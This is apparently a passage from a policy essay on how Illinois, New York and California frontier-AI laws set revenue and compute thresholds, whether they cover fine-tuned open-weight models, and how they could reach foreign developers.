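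The $500 million revenue threshold excludes other developers. Meta, SpaceX and Alibaba are well above it, but a younger company might train a model large enough to qualify and still earn less. In Illinois, such a company would have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. This spares start-ups a heavy burden, but a developer's low revenue does not make its model less dangerous.

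Most application companies fall outside the state laws because they don't train large models from scratch. It is less clear whether the laws cover companies that further train an open-weight model. The Illinois bill counts the computing used for both the original training run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". A company that adapted a model already above the threshold could become a frontier developer if courts read this broadly, but not if they count only changes by the original developer.

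New York's act covers models that operate even partly in the state, which could include a downloaded copy of a large enough Chinese open-weight model. But the state would have difficulty fining a foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States, and it could not recall the downloaded copies.

In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Kimi K3's occasional success in a long simulated network attack suggests that such models could pose these risks soon. Lawmakers could base the threshold for regulation on what a model can do instead of its training cost or its developer's revenue, but someone would then have to test open-weight models before their developers publish the weights.
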